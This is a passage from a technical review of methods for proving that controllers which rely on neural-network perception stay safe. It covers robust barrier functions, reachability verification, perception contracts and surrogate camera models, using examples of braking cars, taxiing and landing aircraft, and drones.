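where $\alpha(B)$ is the permitted rate of fall. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the true state with the estimate $\hat x$ and subtract a penalty:

$$D(\hat x) + G(\hat x)\,u \;-\; \delta\,\bigl(L_D + L_\alpha + L_G\|u\|\bigr) \;\ge\; -\alpha(B(\hat x)).$$

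Each constant $L$ states how much a quantity can change per unit of error in the state, and the three terms of the penalty cover three separate mistakes:

- $\delta L_D$: the machine may be drifting towards danger faster than the estimate implies.
- $\delta L_\alpha$: the machine may be closer to the edge of the safe set, where the permitted rate of fall is smaller.
- $\delta L_G\|u\|$: the action may work less well than predicted. This term grows with the action, so under a poor estimate a violent correction can itself be a hazard.

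If the condition holds for every estimate that can arise in the safe set, the true state never leaves the set. For the braking car, $D = -v$ and $G = -v/b$, with $u$ as the acceleration. Both depend only on the speed, which the wheel sensors supply, so an error in the distance leaves them unchanged and $L_D$ and $L_G$ are zero. With $\alpha(B) = \kappa B$ for some constant $\kappa$, the condition becomes

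$$-v - \frac{v}{b}\,u \;\ge\; -\kappa\left(\hat d - \delta - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right).$$

The filter subtracts the error bound from the estimated distance, as in the calculation with the 29.25-metre threshold. The general formula is needed when errors also affect the speed or the predicted effect of an action.

With a large enough $\delta$, no action satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues derive an error size that is always tolerable in state $x$, assuming that the machine can apply actions of any strength:

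$$\delta(x) < \max\left\{ \frac{\|G(x)\|}{2L_G},\; \frac{D(x) + \alpha(B(x))}{2(L_D + L_\alpha)} \right\}.$$

The first term is large where actions have a strong effect on $B$, and the second where the machine would stay safe without doing anything. Read the other way round, the formula tells the people who train the network where accuracy matters and where to collect more data. (Perception contracts take this idea of a bound that varies with the state further.)

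Besides the error bound, the theorem requires that every image determine the state uniquely and that the same state always give the same image. The first requirement fails for the adult and the child whose outlines coincide. Implementations often let the filter violate the condition slightly, with a large penalty in the optimisation, so that a solution always exists. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this relaxed version does not necessarily enforce safety.

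In a simulation, a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance itself, used a perception model trained on 800 images. It left its safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. The robust filter assumed errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error in its run was 0.201, so strictly the theorem did not cover that run.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the robust filter on a real Segway with a stereo camera. The Segway had to stop within 2 metres of its starting point while its user drove it forward at 1 metre per second. The researchers compared the camera's position estimates with a motion-capture system and set the error bound at 0.4 metres. To ensure that a safe action exists within the motors' limits, the filter keeps a tested balancing controller in reserve and allows only states from which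 that controller can take over. The true and estimated positions both stayed within the 2-metre limit with the robust filter, whereas with the ordinary filter the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds while the estimate stayed within it.

This is good evidence that the penalty matters on real hardware, but weak evidence for the bound itself, which was measured in particular places but is assumed in the proof to hold for every image. Some of the constants $L$ were also estimated, by taking the largest slopes found by sampling in simulation. The camera ran proprietary software that tracks the camera's motion, so the test did not involve recognising anything.

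### When nobody knows the size of the error

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, remove $\delta$ from the filter. Their robust barrier function has to satisfy a stricter version of the ordinary condition, for example

$$D(x) + G(x)\,u + \alpha(B(x)) \;\ge\; \gamma_1\|G(x)\| + \gamma_2\|G(x)\|^2,$$

where the engineer chooses two positive numbers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The controller then simply uses the estimate as if it were the true state.

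The proof treats a wrong estimate as a wrong action. An error in the estimate affects the machine only by changing what the controller does. Let $\sigma$ be the largest change in the action that an error of size $\delta$ can cause. If $\sigma \le \gamma_1$, the original safe set remains invariant. If $\sigma$ is larger, the machine can leave the original set but stays within a larger one, whose edge lies at $B = -\xi$ instead of $B = 0$. With $\alpha(B) = \kappa B$,

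$$\xi = \frac{(\sigma - \gamma_1)^2}{4\kappa\gamma_2}.$$

Safety therefore degrades gradually as the error grows, up to a second, larger limit. With the 2020 filter, safety does not degrade gradually in this way once the error exceeds the bound the filter was built for. In an example with a single state variable that starts slightly outside the safe set, the state grows without limit under the 2020 filter once the error is large enough, but stays bounded under the new one.

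The engineer can build and run this filter without knowing $\delta$, but she needs $\delta$ to know which set stays safe. For the braking car, the larger set contains states from which the car cannot stop until it is $\xi$ metres past the pedestrian. To rule out a collision, she has to add a buffer of at least $\xi$ to the original set, and she can't choose that buffer without a bound on the error.

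Nanayakkara and colleagues show that a robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, provided that there are no limits on the action, but a car's brakes are limited. At the edge of the invariant $d > v^2/2b$, the car is already braking as hard as it can just to keep $B$ constant, so it has no extra braking to meet the right-hand side of the condition. A design that assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared when the car can manage 6 would have some braking in reserve, but its braking distance would be 22.5 metres instead of 18.75.

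Larger values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ do not always help either. They can make a tiny error in the estimate change the controller's action a great deal, which raises $\sigma$. They also make the controller overly cautious. In a simulated corridor one metre wide on each side, a robot with both values set to 2 stayed close to the middle and did not follow its route, although the error was only 0.1. An ordinary filter broke the safety limit even at that error. All these simulations used a formula to add the error to the true state, so the results test the control theory but not any camera.

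### Checking a finished controller with RoVer-CoRe

Barrier functions depend on someone finding a suitable $B$. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead computes where a finished controller is safe. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, assumes that the estimate is the true state plus an error inside a fixed box, and that the error takes the worst value in the box at every moment. The method works backwards in time on a grid of states to calculate how close to failure such errors can bring the machine within a set period. States from which they can't cause a failure are safe for that period.

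If the controller is simple enough that the worst error can be found directly, the calculation is exact except for the resolution of the grid. For a neural network controller, RoVer-CoRe uses a network verifier to bound the actions that errors in the box can produce. This is an ordinary verification problem, because the controller's inputs are positions and angles, and the box supplies the input condition that images lack. The result is conservative, so it may mark some safe states as unsafe. On a test problem with one obstacle, the region that the older tool NNV 2.0 marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's.

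The first case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network reads images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. Failure means straying 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images, then assumed that errors stay within a box just large enough to contain a chosen share of those measured. With a box covering up to 99.68% of the measured errors, they could prove that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7% the proof failed for the original controller, but a search over other controller settings found some for which it succeeded.

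The proof covers every run in which all errors stay inside the box. In testing, 99.68% of errors did, but that figure is not the probability that a run is safe. If the camera delivered ten images a second, a 20-second run would contain 200 images, and on average 0.64 of them would produce an error outside the box. One such error may not push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover what happens after it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can turn measured shares like the 99.68% into bounds that hold with a stated probability.

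In the second study, a lunar rover navigates in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres every second until it turns on its headlights, which reset the error to zero. RoVer-CoRe computes how long the rover can safely drive before it needs the lights. Of these methods, this one comes closest to the second assumption that the braking car needed, because the bound depends on the time since the last good measurement. Lin and colleagues also found that testing with random errors missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found, even with 10,000 simulated runs from each starting state.

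Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, because one can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error. This seems right for an aircraft's position on a runway, though with a very large bound no useful guarantee could be proved. But the argument doesn't cover a pedestrian the network never reports, because there is no estimate whose error could be bounded.

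### Accuracy under known noise against robustness to new noise

A controller can average each camera reading with a prediction based on the car's last position and speed, and its designer has to decide how much weight the camera gets. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-Based Control* (2019), Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti prove that this choice involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They consider a system with linear dynamics and a linear filter that estimates the state from the output of a learned perception module. The filter is accurate if its mean squared error is low under the noise measured in training, and robust if this error grows little when the noise in operation is different.

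A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose the prediction is typically off by 2 metres and the camera by 1 metre in daylight, with independent errors that average zero. If the camera gets weight $w$, the mean squared error is

$$4(1-w)^2 + R\,w^2,$$

where $R$ is the camera's own mean squared error, 1 in daylight. The best weight for daylight is 0.8, which gives 0.8. If the camera's typical error rises to 3 metres at dusk, $R$ becomes 9 and the result is 5.92. A weight of 0.4 is worse in daylight, at 1.6, but gives only 2.88 at dusk. The filter that makes the best use of a good camera suffers most when the camera gets worse.

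The result gives a reason to be careful with error figures from the training conditions, because a filter tuned to those figures will look best in the conditions where engineers measured it. The result does not imply that a more accurate network is less robust, since a camera with smaller errors both by day and at dusk would improve all four numbers. It also concerns average errors, whereas the proofs above need a bound on the largest error.

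### Shields that use probabilities

Shields for reinforcement learning usually need a yes or no for each fact, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. A network typically produces a probability, and rounding it discards the uncertainty, so a 40% chance of an obstacle is treated as no obstacle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) give the shield the probability itself.

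In their driving example, the network gives an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, and a rule written by hand states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shield then adjusts how often the learner chooses each action $a$:

$$\text{new probability of } a = \text{old probability of } a \times \frac{P(\text{safe if } a)}{P(\text{safe overall})}.$$

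To simplify the example, suppose that the learner would accelerate or brake with equal probability and that braking is always safe. The overall probability of safety is then 0.64, and the shield reduces the probability of accelerating towards the probable obstacle from 50% to about 22%. A traditional shield that treats an 80% chance of an obstacle as certain would never allow the car to accelerate.

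Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in two simple games and a car-racing simulation, with sensor networks that were more than 99% accurate. Their learner broke the safety rules 24.5% less often during training than one with a traditional shield like Hunt and colleagues', and 51.3% less often than one with no shield. In the racing simulation, the traditional shield did worse than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum. Yang and colleagues' method does not guarantee that there will be no violations. The paper's proof that the learner learns the best safe behaviour applies only when the safety information is perfect.

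A probabilistic shield needs roughly correct probabilities rather than a bound on the error. If the network gives a pedestrian in a dark coat a 1% chance of being there, accelerating counts as 99.1% safe under the same rule, and the shield barely changes the learner's choice.

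## What is a perception contract, and how far does its guarantee reach?

A fixed error bound doesn't suit the braking car. An error of 10 metres changes nothing if the pedestrian is 60 metres away, but at 19 metres an error of 1.3 metres can cause a collision. A perception contract instead specifies, for each true state, which estimates the control system can receive and still maintain its invariant. Engineers derive the contract from the controller and the invariant, so it defines correct perception without reference to pixels.

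The contract can be worked out by hand for the car with its original 0.1-second cycle. At 15 metres per second, the controller holds the car's speed if the reported distance is above 20.25 metres and brakes otherwise.

- If the true distance is above 20.25 metres, holding and braking both keep the car in the invariant, so every estimate is acceptable.
- If the true distance is between 18.75 and 20.25 metres, only braking does, so the estimate must be 20.25 metres or less.

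The same reasoning gives smaller thresholds at lower speeds. With the pedestrian at 19 metres, a report of 25 metres violates the contract, while a report of 5 metres satisfies it because braking early is safe. The contract also covers missed detections, which an error bound cannot do, by treating "no pedestrian" as another possible output that is acceptable only when the pedestrian is more than 20.25 metres away. However, the contract protects only safety. A perception module that always reports a distance of zero satisfies it in every state, even though the car would never move.

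### Conformance and correctness

Let $R$ be the invariant, $E'$ the set of environments that the contract covers, and $M(x)$ the set of estimates it allows in state $x$. In the notation of the closed loop, Miao and colleagues give two conditions:

$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in R,\; e \in E'$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(\hat y)) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in R,\; \hat y \in M(x)$$

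Conformance means the real perception module produces only estimates that the contract allows. Correctness means the controller keeps the system within the invariant when it acts on any allowed estimate. A larger $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a system which satisfies both conditions and starts inside the invariant stays safe. The proof is by induction. Suppose the state $x_t$ lies in $R$. By conformance, the estimate $h(x_t,e)$ lies in $M(x_t)$. By correctness, acting on that estimate leads to a state in $R$, and the argument repeats. The original proof about the braking car lacked this result for $f(x, g(h(x,e)))$. The theorem also requires that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings can reproduce every move of the real ones. For example,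 if the model lets the car skid by up to some amount, the theorem covers real skids up to that amount.

Correctness involves only the dynamics, the controller, the contract and the invariant. All four have formulas, so a solver can try to prove correctness. Conformance involves $h$, and therefore the camera, which has no formal definition. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance formally, and propose testing it on images with known ground truth.

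Checking individual estimates against $M(x)$ gives testers the oracle they were missing. It is also stricter than checking whether the car stays in its invariant during a test drive. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, heading towards the middle lane, whose network detects only two lanes. The resulting estimate places the car in the left lane, and the car keeps its heading. At low speed it still stays in the invariant, so a slow test drive would not reveal the error, but at higher speed the same estimate causes it to leave the invariant. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed, because correctness has to hold for every state in the invariant with that position and heading. Evaluating the contract takes about 0.003 seconds, which is fast enough to do while driving. But it requires ground truth, so it works only in simulation or at a site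 with extra position sensors.

### Learning a contract from images

The idea began in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, where Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) called it an abstraction of the perception module. They wanted an abstraction to be safe, close to the real module, and simple enough for a person to understand. They fitted a piecewise linear function to the module's outputs to get the typical estimate for each true state. They surrounded that estimate with the largest set that still kept the system safe, then checked the result with a program verifier that analysed the controller's code.

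These sets had simple shapes such as spheres, so they could leave out many harmless estimates that the network actually produced. Astorga and colleagues require a contract to include every harmless estimate in the training data. They compared the two methods on lane tracking, dividing the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. The older method took 5.3 seconds per region and gave a result in all 40, while the new one took over 90 seconds and succeeded in 33 or 38, depending on the setting. But in regions where some training estimates were harmful, the new contracts contained all the harmless ones, while the older method's sets contained only 51% of them on average and none in the worst region.

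For the braking car, a person can write down the largest possible contract. A steering controller uses trigonometric functions, and the set of all acceptable pairs of state and estimate may have no simple formula. Astorga and colleagues therefore let a program search for a smaller set that does:

1. Run the perception module on images with known ground truth. A solver labels each pair of true state and estimate as harmless or harmful, depending on whether acting on the estimate always preserves the invariant.
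2. Fit a decision tree that separates the harmless pairs from the harmful ones without error. Each branch of the tree compares a sum or difference of the variables with a constant.
3. Let the solver search for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant.
4. If the solver finds such a counterexample, add it to the data as a harmful pair and return to step 2. Otherwise the tree is the contract.

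The solver, a commercial optimisation program called Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns spurious counterexamples, which are pairs that the tree already rejects. Astorga and colleagues filter these out with another solver, Z3. If Gurobi returns only spurious counterexamples, they accept the contract, but they concede that they have "technically" not proved it safe. In these cases the contract lacks a proof of correctness, the condition that is supposed to have one. A better solver could supply that proof, but it would not help establish conformance.

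### The lane-tracking study

The main test used a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet detected the lane markings, and other code then computed the car's heading and its distance from the centre line. The training data were 24,144 pairs, each matching a true state with its estimate, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

The invariant rests on a single number that combines the distance $d$ from the centre line in metres with the heading error $\psi$ in radians:

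$$V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}.$$

In the strict version, $V$ must never increase from one step to the next. Near the centre line even a very accurate network breaks this rule, because a small error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side of the line, and it then steers away from the line. In the relaxed version, $V$ may increase as long as it stays at or below 1. This still keeps the car in its lane. The starting states have a $V$ of at most 1.23, so the car never gets more than 1.23 metres from the centre line, and the edge of the lane is at 2 metres.

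All training estimates were harmless in 22 of the 40 regions with the strict invariant and in 30 with the relaxed one. Astorga and colleagues tried two kinds of formula, one that uses only the errors in distance and heading and one that uses the true and estimated values separately. The table gives the number of regions in which the search found a contract.

| Invariant | Speed (m/s) | Formula uses | Regions with only harmless estimates | Regions with some harmful estimates |
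| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 2.8 | errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 | separate values | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | separate values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | separate values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

(The text of the paper claims 30 of 30 for separate values at constant speed as well, but its own table has 26.)

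Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on new images by simulating 800 drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 estimates. They measured precision, which they define as the share of estimates that a contract correctly classifies as harmless or harmful. The contracts were least reliable in the regions where the network itself makes harmful errors. With the relaxed invariant, precision was 99.9% in regions where all training estimates had been harmless. In regions where some had been harmful, it was 79.6% for formulas that use errors and 88.6% for formulas that use separate values. The worst result was 53.6%, little better than chance, for the strict invariant with separate values in these same regions.

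Precision differs from conformance. When a contract correctly rejects a harmful estimate, the rejection counts toward precision, even though the network has violated the contract.

Astorga and colleagues state that the system with its current network is "evidently not safe". When the car is at the edge of the road and points away from the centre, perception often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. Some training images lead to this. For the ten regions with such images, the search builds a contract from the harmless images only, and the network is known not to conform to it. The theorem requires conformance in every state the car can reach, so the contracts for the other 30 regions prove the car safe only if it cannot drive from them into these ten.

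A study of a robot that drives between rows of corn gave similar results. A network estimates the robot's position in the 76-centimetre gap between rows. Using 7,733 image pairs, the search found contracts in all 25 regions when the formula used separate values. When the formula used only errors, the search found contracts in all 14 regions where every estimate was harmless, but in only 4 of the other 11. The tolerable error here depends on where the robot is, and a formula based on errors alone cannot express that within a region.

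### One contract in numbers

Astorga and colleagues print one of the learned contracts. It applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 metres to the left of the centre line and points slightly towards it. Let $y$ be the true distance to the left of the line and $\theta$ the true heading, which is negative when the car points towards the line. The perception module reports $\hat d$ and $\hat\psi$, which should equal $-y$ and $-\theta$. The contract is:

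- If $y + \theta + \hat d + \hat\psi \ge 0.163$, accept the estimate only if $y + \theta - \hat\psi \ge 0.859$ and $y + \theta + \hat d + \hat\psi < 0.415$.
- Otherwise, accept it only if $\theta + \hat\psi < 0.132$.

Suppose a car is at $y = 0.9$ metres with $\theta = -0.13$ (about 7 degrees towards the line), and the module reports the heading exactly, so $\hat\psi = 0.13$. The headings cancel, and the sum in the opening condition becomes $0.9 + \hat d$, which is the amount by which the module underestimates the distance from the centre line.

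If the module underestimates the distance by 0.1 metres, the sum is below 0.163 and the other rule applies. Since $\theta + \hat\psi = 0$, the contract accepts the estimate. If it underestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the sum exceeds 0.163, and $y + \theta - \hat\psi = 0.64$ is below 0.859, so the contract rejects the estimate. If it overestimates the distance by 1 metre, the sum is $-1$ and the contract accepts the estimate.

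The asymmetry makes sense because a car that overestimates its distance from the line steers back more sharply, while one that underestimates it steers back too gently. According to the paper's equations, a car travelling at 2.8 metres per second moves 2.0 centimetres closer to the line in one 0.05-second step if its estimate is exact, and 4.1 centimetres closer with the one-metre overestimate.

With the rejected estimate, however, the car still moves 1.6 centimetres closer and $V$ still falls, so the contract rejects a harmless estimate. The definition permits this because a contract must exclude every harmful estimate but doesn't have to include every harmless one outside the training data. The contract's boundary depends partly on which images and counterexamples the learner was given. At $y = 1.2$ metres with the same heading, the same contract accepts underestimates of up to 0.415 metres.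 Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, and the printed contract supports that doubt.

### Shrinking the operational design domain

The lane-tracking contracts covered a fixed set of roads and two kinds of light. If a network performs badly in some environments, a contract wide enough for conformance will be too wide for correctness. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) remove environments until a contract can meet both conditions. The remaining environments, found from data, form an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

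The main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abort the landing.

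The contract assigns each true state a ball of allowed estimates. Ordinary regression on sampled images gives the centre of the ball, and another regression sets the radius so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside. The algorithm then computes every state the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate in the ball. If all these states lie within the boxes, the contract is correct. If at some moment they all lie outside the box, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fits a new contract.

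The contract has to cover all the states the aircraft can reach, but its purpose is to find out which states those are. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that this apparent circularity can be resolved by starting with a very rough outer estimate of the reachable states and then using the contract to prove a much tighter one.

They varied the intensity of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from $-0.1$ to 0.6 radians. For one set of starting positions, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 refinements. It removed much of the range below an intensity of 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed conditions with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the sun made up for the dim light and landing stayed possible.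 An engineer who wrote the ODD by hand as a minimum and a maximum brightness would probably have missed both exceptions.

All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions failed it. The algorithm found a counterexample for another set of starting positions, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions failed.

The same method worked for a small drone flying through a sequence of gates in a simulator built from photographs of a laboratory, with varying fog and light. After 23 refinements, the algorithm found an ODD close to clear air and normal light. The drone completed all 20 test flights inside this ODD and failed in 19 of 20 outside it.

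These tests are good evidence that the method separates favourable from unfavourable conditions, but only for the conditions it varies. If it never varied the runway paint, the ODD gives no information about worn paint. Someone also has to confirm before each landing that the light and the sun are within the permitted region, which has an irregular shape.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the method from staying safe to stability. An aircraft is stable in their sense if it always converges to a small region around its intended path. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from that path, much as $V$ did for the car. For every state outside the target region and every estimate the contract allows, $V$ has to fall at no less than a set rate:

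$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \hat y) \le -W(x) \quad \text{for every } \hat y \in M(x).$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, so the left side is the rate of change of $V$. In the landing study, $W$ is 0.001 outside the target region, in which the position error is at most 3.6 metres. The algorithm divides the states into small cells and computes an upper bound on the left side for each. If the condition fails anywhere outside the target, the algorithm shrinks the ODD and fits a new contract.

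An engineer can take the candidate for $V$ from the design of the controller with perfect perception. Li, Ji and colleagues used images with the same ranges of light and sun angle as the earlier study, and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports in which they varied the light from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. For both kinds of images, they found a contract and an ODD under which they could show that the aircraft was stable.

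### Conformance for most of the samples

The definition of a contract demands conformance in every state and every environment it covers. The algorithms for landing and drone flight deliver it only for a chosen share of samples. To estimate that share to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ that the estimate is too high by more than that, they use

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

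samples. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, this is about 23,000. The landing study set $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and $\delta$ at 0.001, which takes about 34,500.

The number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables, unlike the number needed to estimate the error's steepest slope. This is because the formula concerns only a share of all samples, while the slope estimate has to hold even at the worst point.

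But the theorem needs estimates to conform to the contract even at the worst point, because it is proved by induction and a single estimate outside the contract breaks the proof. In the landing study, the required share of estimates inside the contract was 90%. In the 30 test landings, the contract contained 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates, or 98.6%, which still left nearly 14 per landing outside it on average. All 30 landings met the requirement, though one left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable. For the drone, the required share was only 70%, so up to three estimates in ten could fall outside. The successful flights show that the drone tolerates many such estimates, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

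So the algorithms prove correctness, meaning that the aircraft would land safely if perception stayed inside the contract. Li, Yang and colleagues word their theorem accordingly. Li, Ji and colleagues state that their algorithm outputs a Lyapunov perception contract, which by their definition includes conformance everywhere. That statement is too strong, because the algorithm establishes conformance only by sampling.

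The formula for $n$ is valid for a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but the algorithms fit the contract to the same samples they count. The contract will therefore tend to look better on those samples than on new ones. Testing the finished contract on fresh samples would solve this, and the 30 landings partly do so.

The share also depends on how the engineers draw their samples. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume the same distribution in operation as in sampling. In the drone study, they sampled along the planned route because the drone's position estimate depends on earlier images as well as the current one. This makes the share more relevant to flights along that route but less relevant to other flights.

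Popular accounts can omit these conditions. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that the group behind these contracts had proved the safety of lane tracking in cars and of landing systems for aircraft, and that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft that year. In its own paper, however, the group wrote that the safety of lane tracking is impossible to prove because nobody can formalise the environment.

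### Using a contract while driving

Checking an estimate against a contract requires the true state, which a car on the road doesn't have. An inverse contract instead maps the estimate to a set of states that should include the true one, so the controller can prepare for all of them.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to output such a set as an ellipsoid. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that covered the whole room would always contain the true value but be useless. They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land within a box 10 centimetres wide around the centre of a landing pad. The quadcopter found the pad with a camera and a printed marker similar to a QR code. Most of the error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the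 quadcopter took their measurements at different moments.

The ellipsoids missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of the test samples. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used them, but a controller that used the raw estimate failed. Unlike the algorithms for landing aircraft, this method has a theorem that accounts for fitting to the samples. The theorem adds a term to the error, and this term grows with the number of parameters in the network and shrinks with the number of samples. The guarantee is still probabilistic and applies to data like the training data. The marker is also much easier to find than a pedestrian, because its designers chose exactly what it looks like.

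Miao and colleagues apply the idea to the cruise control from the beginning of the report. Their set of possible states is the preimage of the contract,

$$M^{-1}(\hat y) = \{\, x : \hat y \in M(x) \,\}.$$

The system picks the riskiest state in this set that still lies in the invariant, and the controller acts as if it were the true state. For the braking car with a fixed error bound of 3 metres, the riskiest state has the pedestrian closest, so the method amounts to subtracting 3 metres from the estimated distance. With a learned preimage, the amount subtracted can be larger in fog and smaller in clear weather.

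Miao and colleagues prove that this preserves the invariant if the perception module conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The condition on risk is natural for the distance to the car ahead but less natural for steering. If risk is the distance from the lane centre, as in their own illustration, a car at the left edge and a car at the right edge are equally at risk, but steering right keeps only the car at the left edge in its lane. The problem arises only if the set of possible states is wide enough to include both positions, which should be rare. They chose the weights in their actual risk measure by trial and error.

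The paper appeared in September 2026, but the work is older. Miao's master's thesis (2024) had already dealt with controllers that can manage unreliable perception. The experiments ran in the CARLA simulator, using one network to detect the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to detect the lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect perception. When it relied on the networks, it completed only the 9 in clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain.

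Correction made 33 of the 45 safe. In these, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the safety did not come from driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 failures the true state had not always been in the computed set, which means conformance had failed. They had trained the network that computes the set on about 5,000 samples from three hours of driving, and on test data its set included the true state 91.2% of the time.

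Conformance explains only part of the pattern, though. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering controller, which recovered only 6 of its 15 unsafe scenarios. Another controller recovered all 15 on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same networks. Some controllers evidently tolerate bad estimates that others don't, and a condition on perception alone cannot capture this difference.

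Missed detections limit the method more severely. Suppose the braking car's network sometimes reports no pedestrian in fog when one is 19 metres away. For the network to conform to the contract, the set of states for the output "no pedestrian" must include a pedestrian at 19 metres. The riskiest-state rule would then make the car brake on every empty road. If the contract left that state out, the car would drive on towards the pedestrian when the network missed them.

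## Can a proof include a model of the camera?

One response to the camera's missing definition is to supply one. If a function $\hat c$ maps each state to an image, a verifier can join it to the perception network $N$ and treat the two as one larger network, which takes in a state and puts out an estimate of that state. For the braking car and distances around 19 metres, correct perception then becomes

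$$\text{for every } d \in [18.5,\, 19.5] \text{ and every } z \in Z:\quad |N(\hat c(d,z)) - d| \le 0.5.$$

Here $z$ stands for whatever else alters the image, such as the light. The input condition is now a range of distances instead of a formula over pixels, and the verifier searches over a few numbers instead of thousands. The function $\hat c$ is a surrogate camera model. Researchers have built such models from simulators, trained networks or projective geometry.

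### A simulator inside the formula

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, start from the simulators that car makers already use to train and test their networks. A simulator $g$ takes a list of settings $s$, which includes the road, the weather, and the number and positions of the pedestrians, and draws the image $g(s)$. The perception network $p$ has to recover the settings from the image:

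$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad \|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The simulator's settings include the position of every pedestrian, so nobody has to infer it from the pixels. A pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws when the settings include one.

The network doesn't have to recover settings that are irrelevant to driving, such as decorative details. A separate module uses the recovered settings to choose the action. If the car moves to a country with different traffic rules, engineers only have to re-verify this second module.

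The verifier needs the simulator as a formula, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote a program that translates neural networks into the input language of logic solvers, but they left the translation of simulators to future work. Their example simulator is a short script that draws one-pixel white obstacles on a black background. The network must output a command to change direction whenever an obstacle lies in the lower half of the image. "Some pixel in the lower half is white" is already a formula over the pixels, so the example avoids the difficulty that the simulator was meant to solve. They left the solver's results to a later version of the paper.

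### Networks that draw the image

Verifiers can already handle neural networks, so a network trained to generate images is easier to include in a proof than a simulator's code. Serrano and colleagues built such a network for their lane-marker problem and called the method Generate and Verify. They collected 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, and recorded the car's true angle and distance from the marker for each one. They cropped the images, converted them to black and white, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. They then trained a small network, the decoder, to generate the image from the distance and angle. Finally, they joined the decoder to the perception network and divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells.

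The solver proved that every estimate in 218 cells is within 0.25 metres of the true distance. It found a counterexample in 56 cells and reached no conclusion in 126. The run took 208 hours. Unlike a proof of local robustness, the proof for each of the 218 cells covers infinitely many positions of the car.

Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can put a car in that position and see whether the real camera causes the same error. The engineer can't check a proof this way, because no single position could confirm it.

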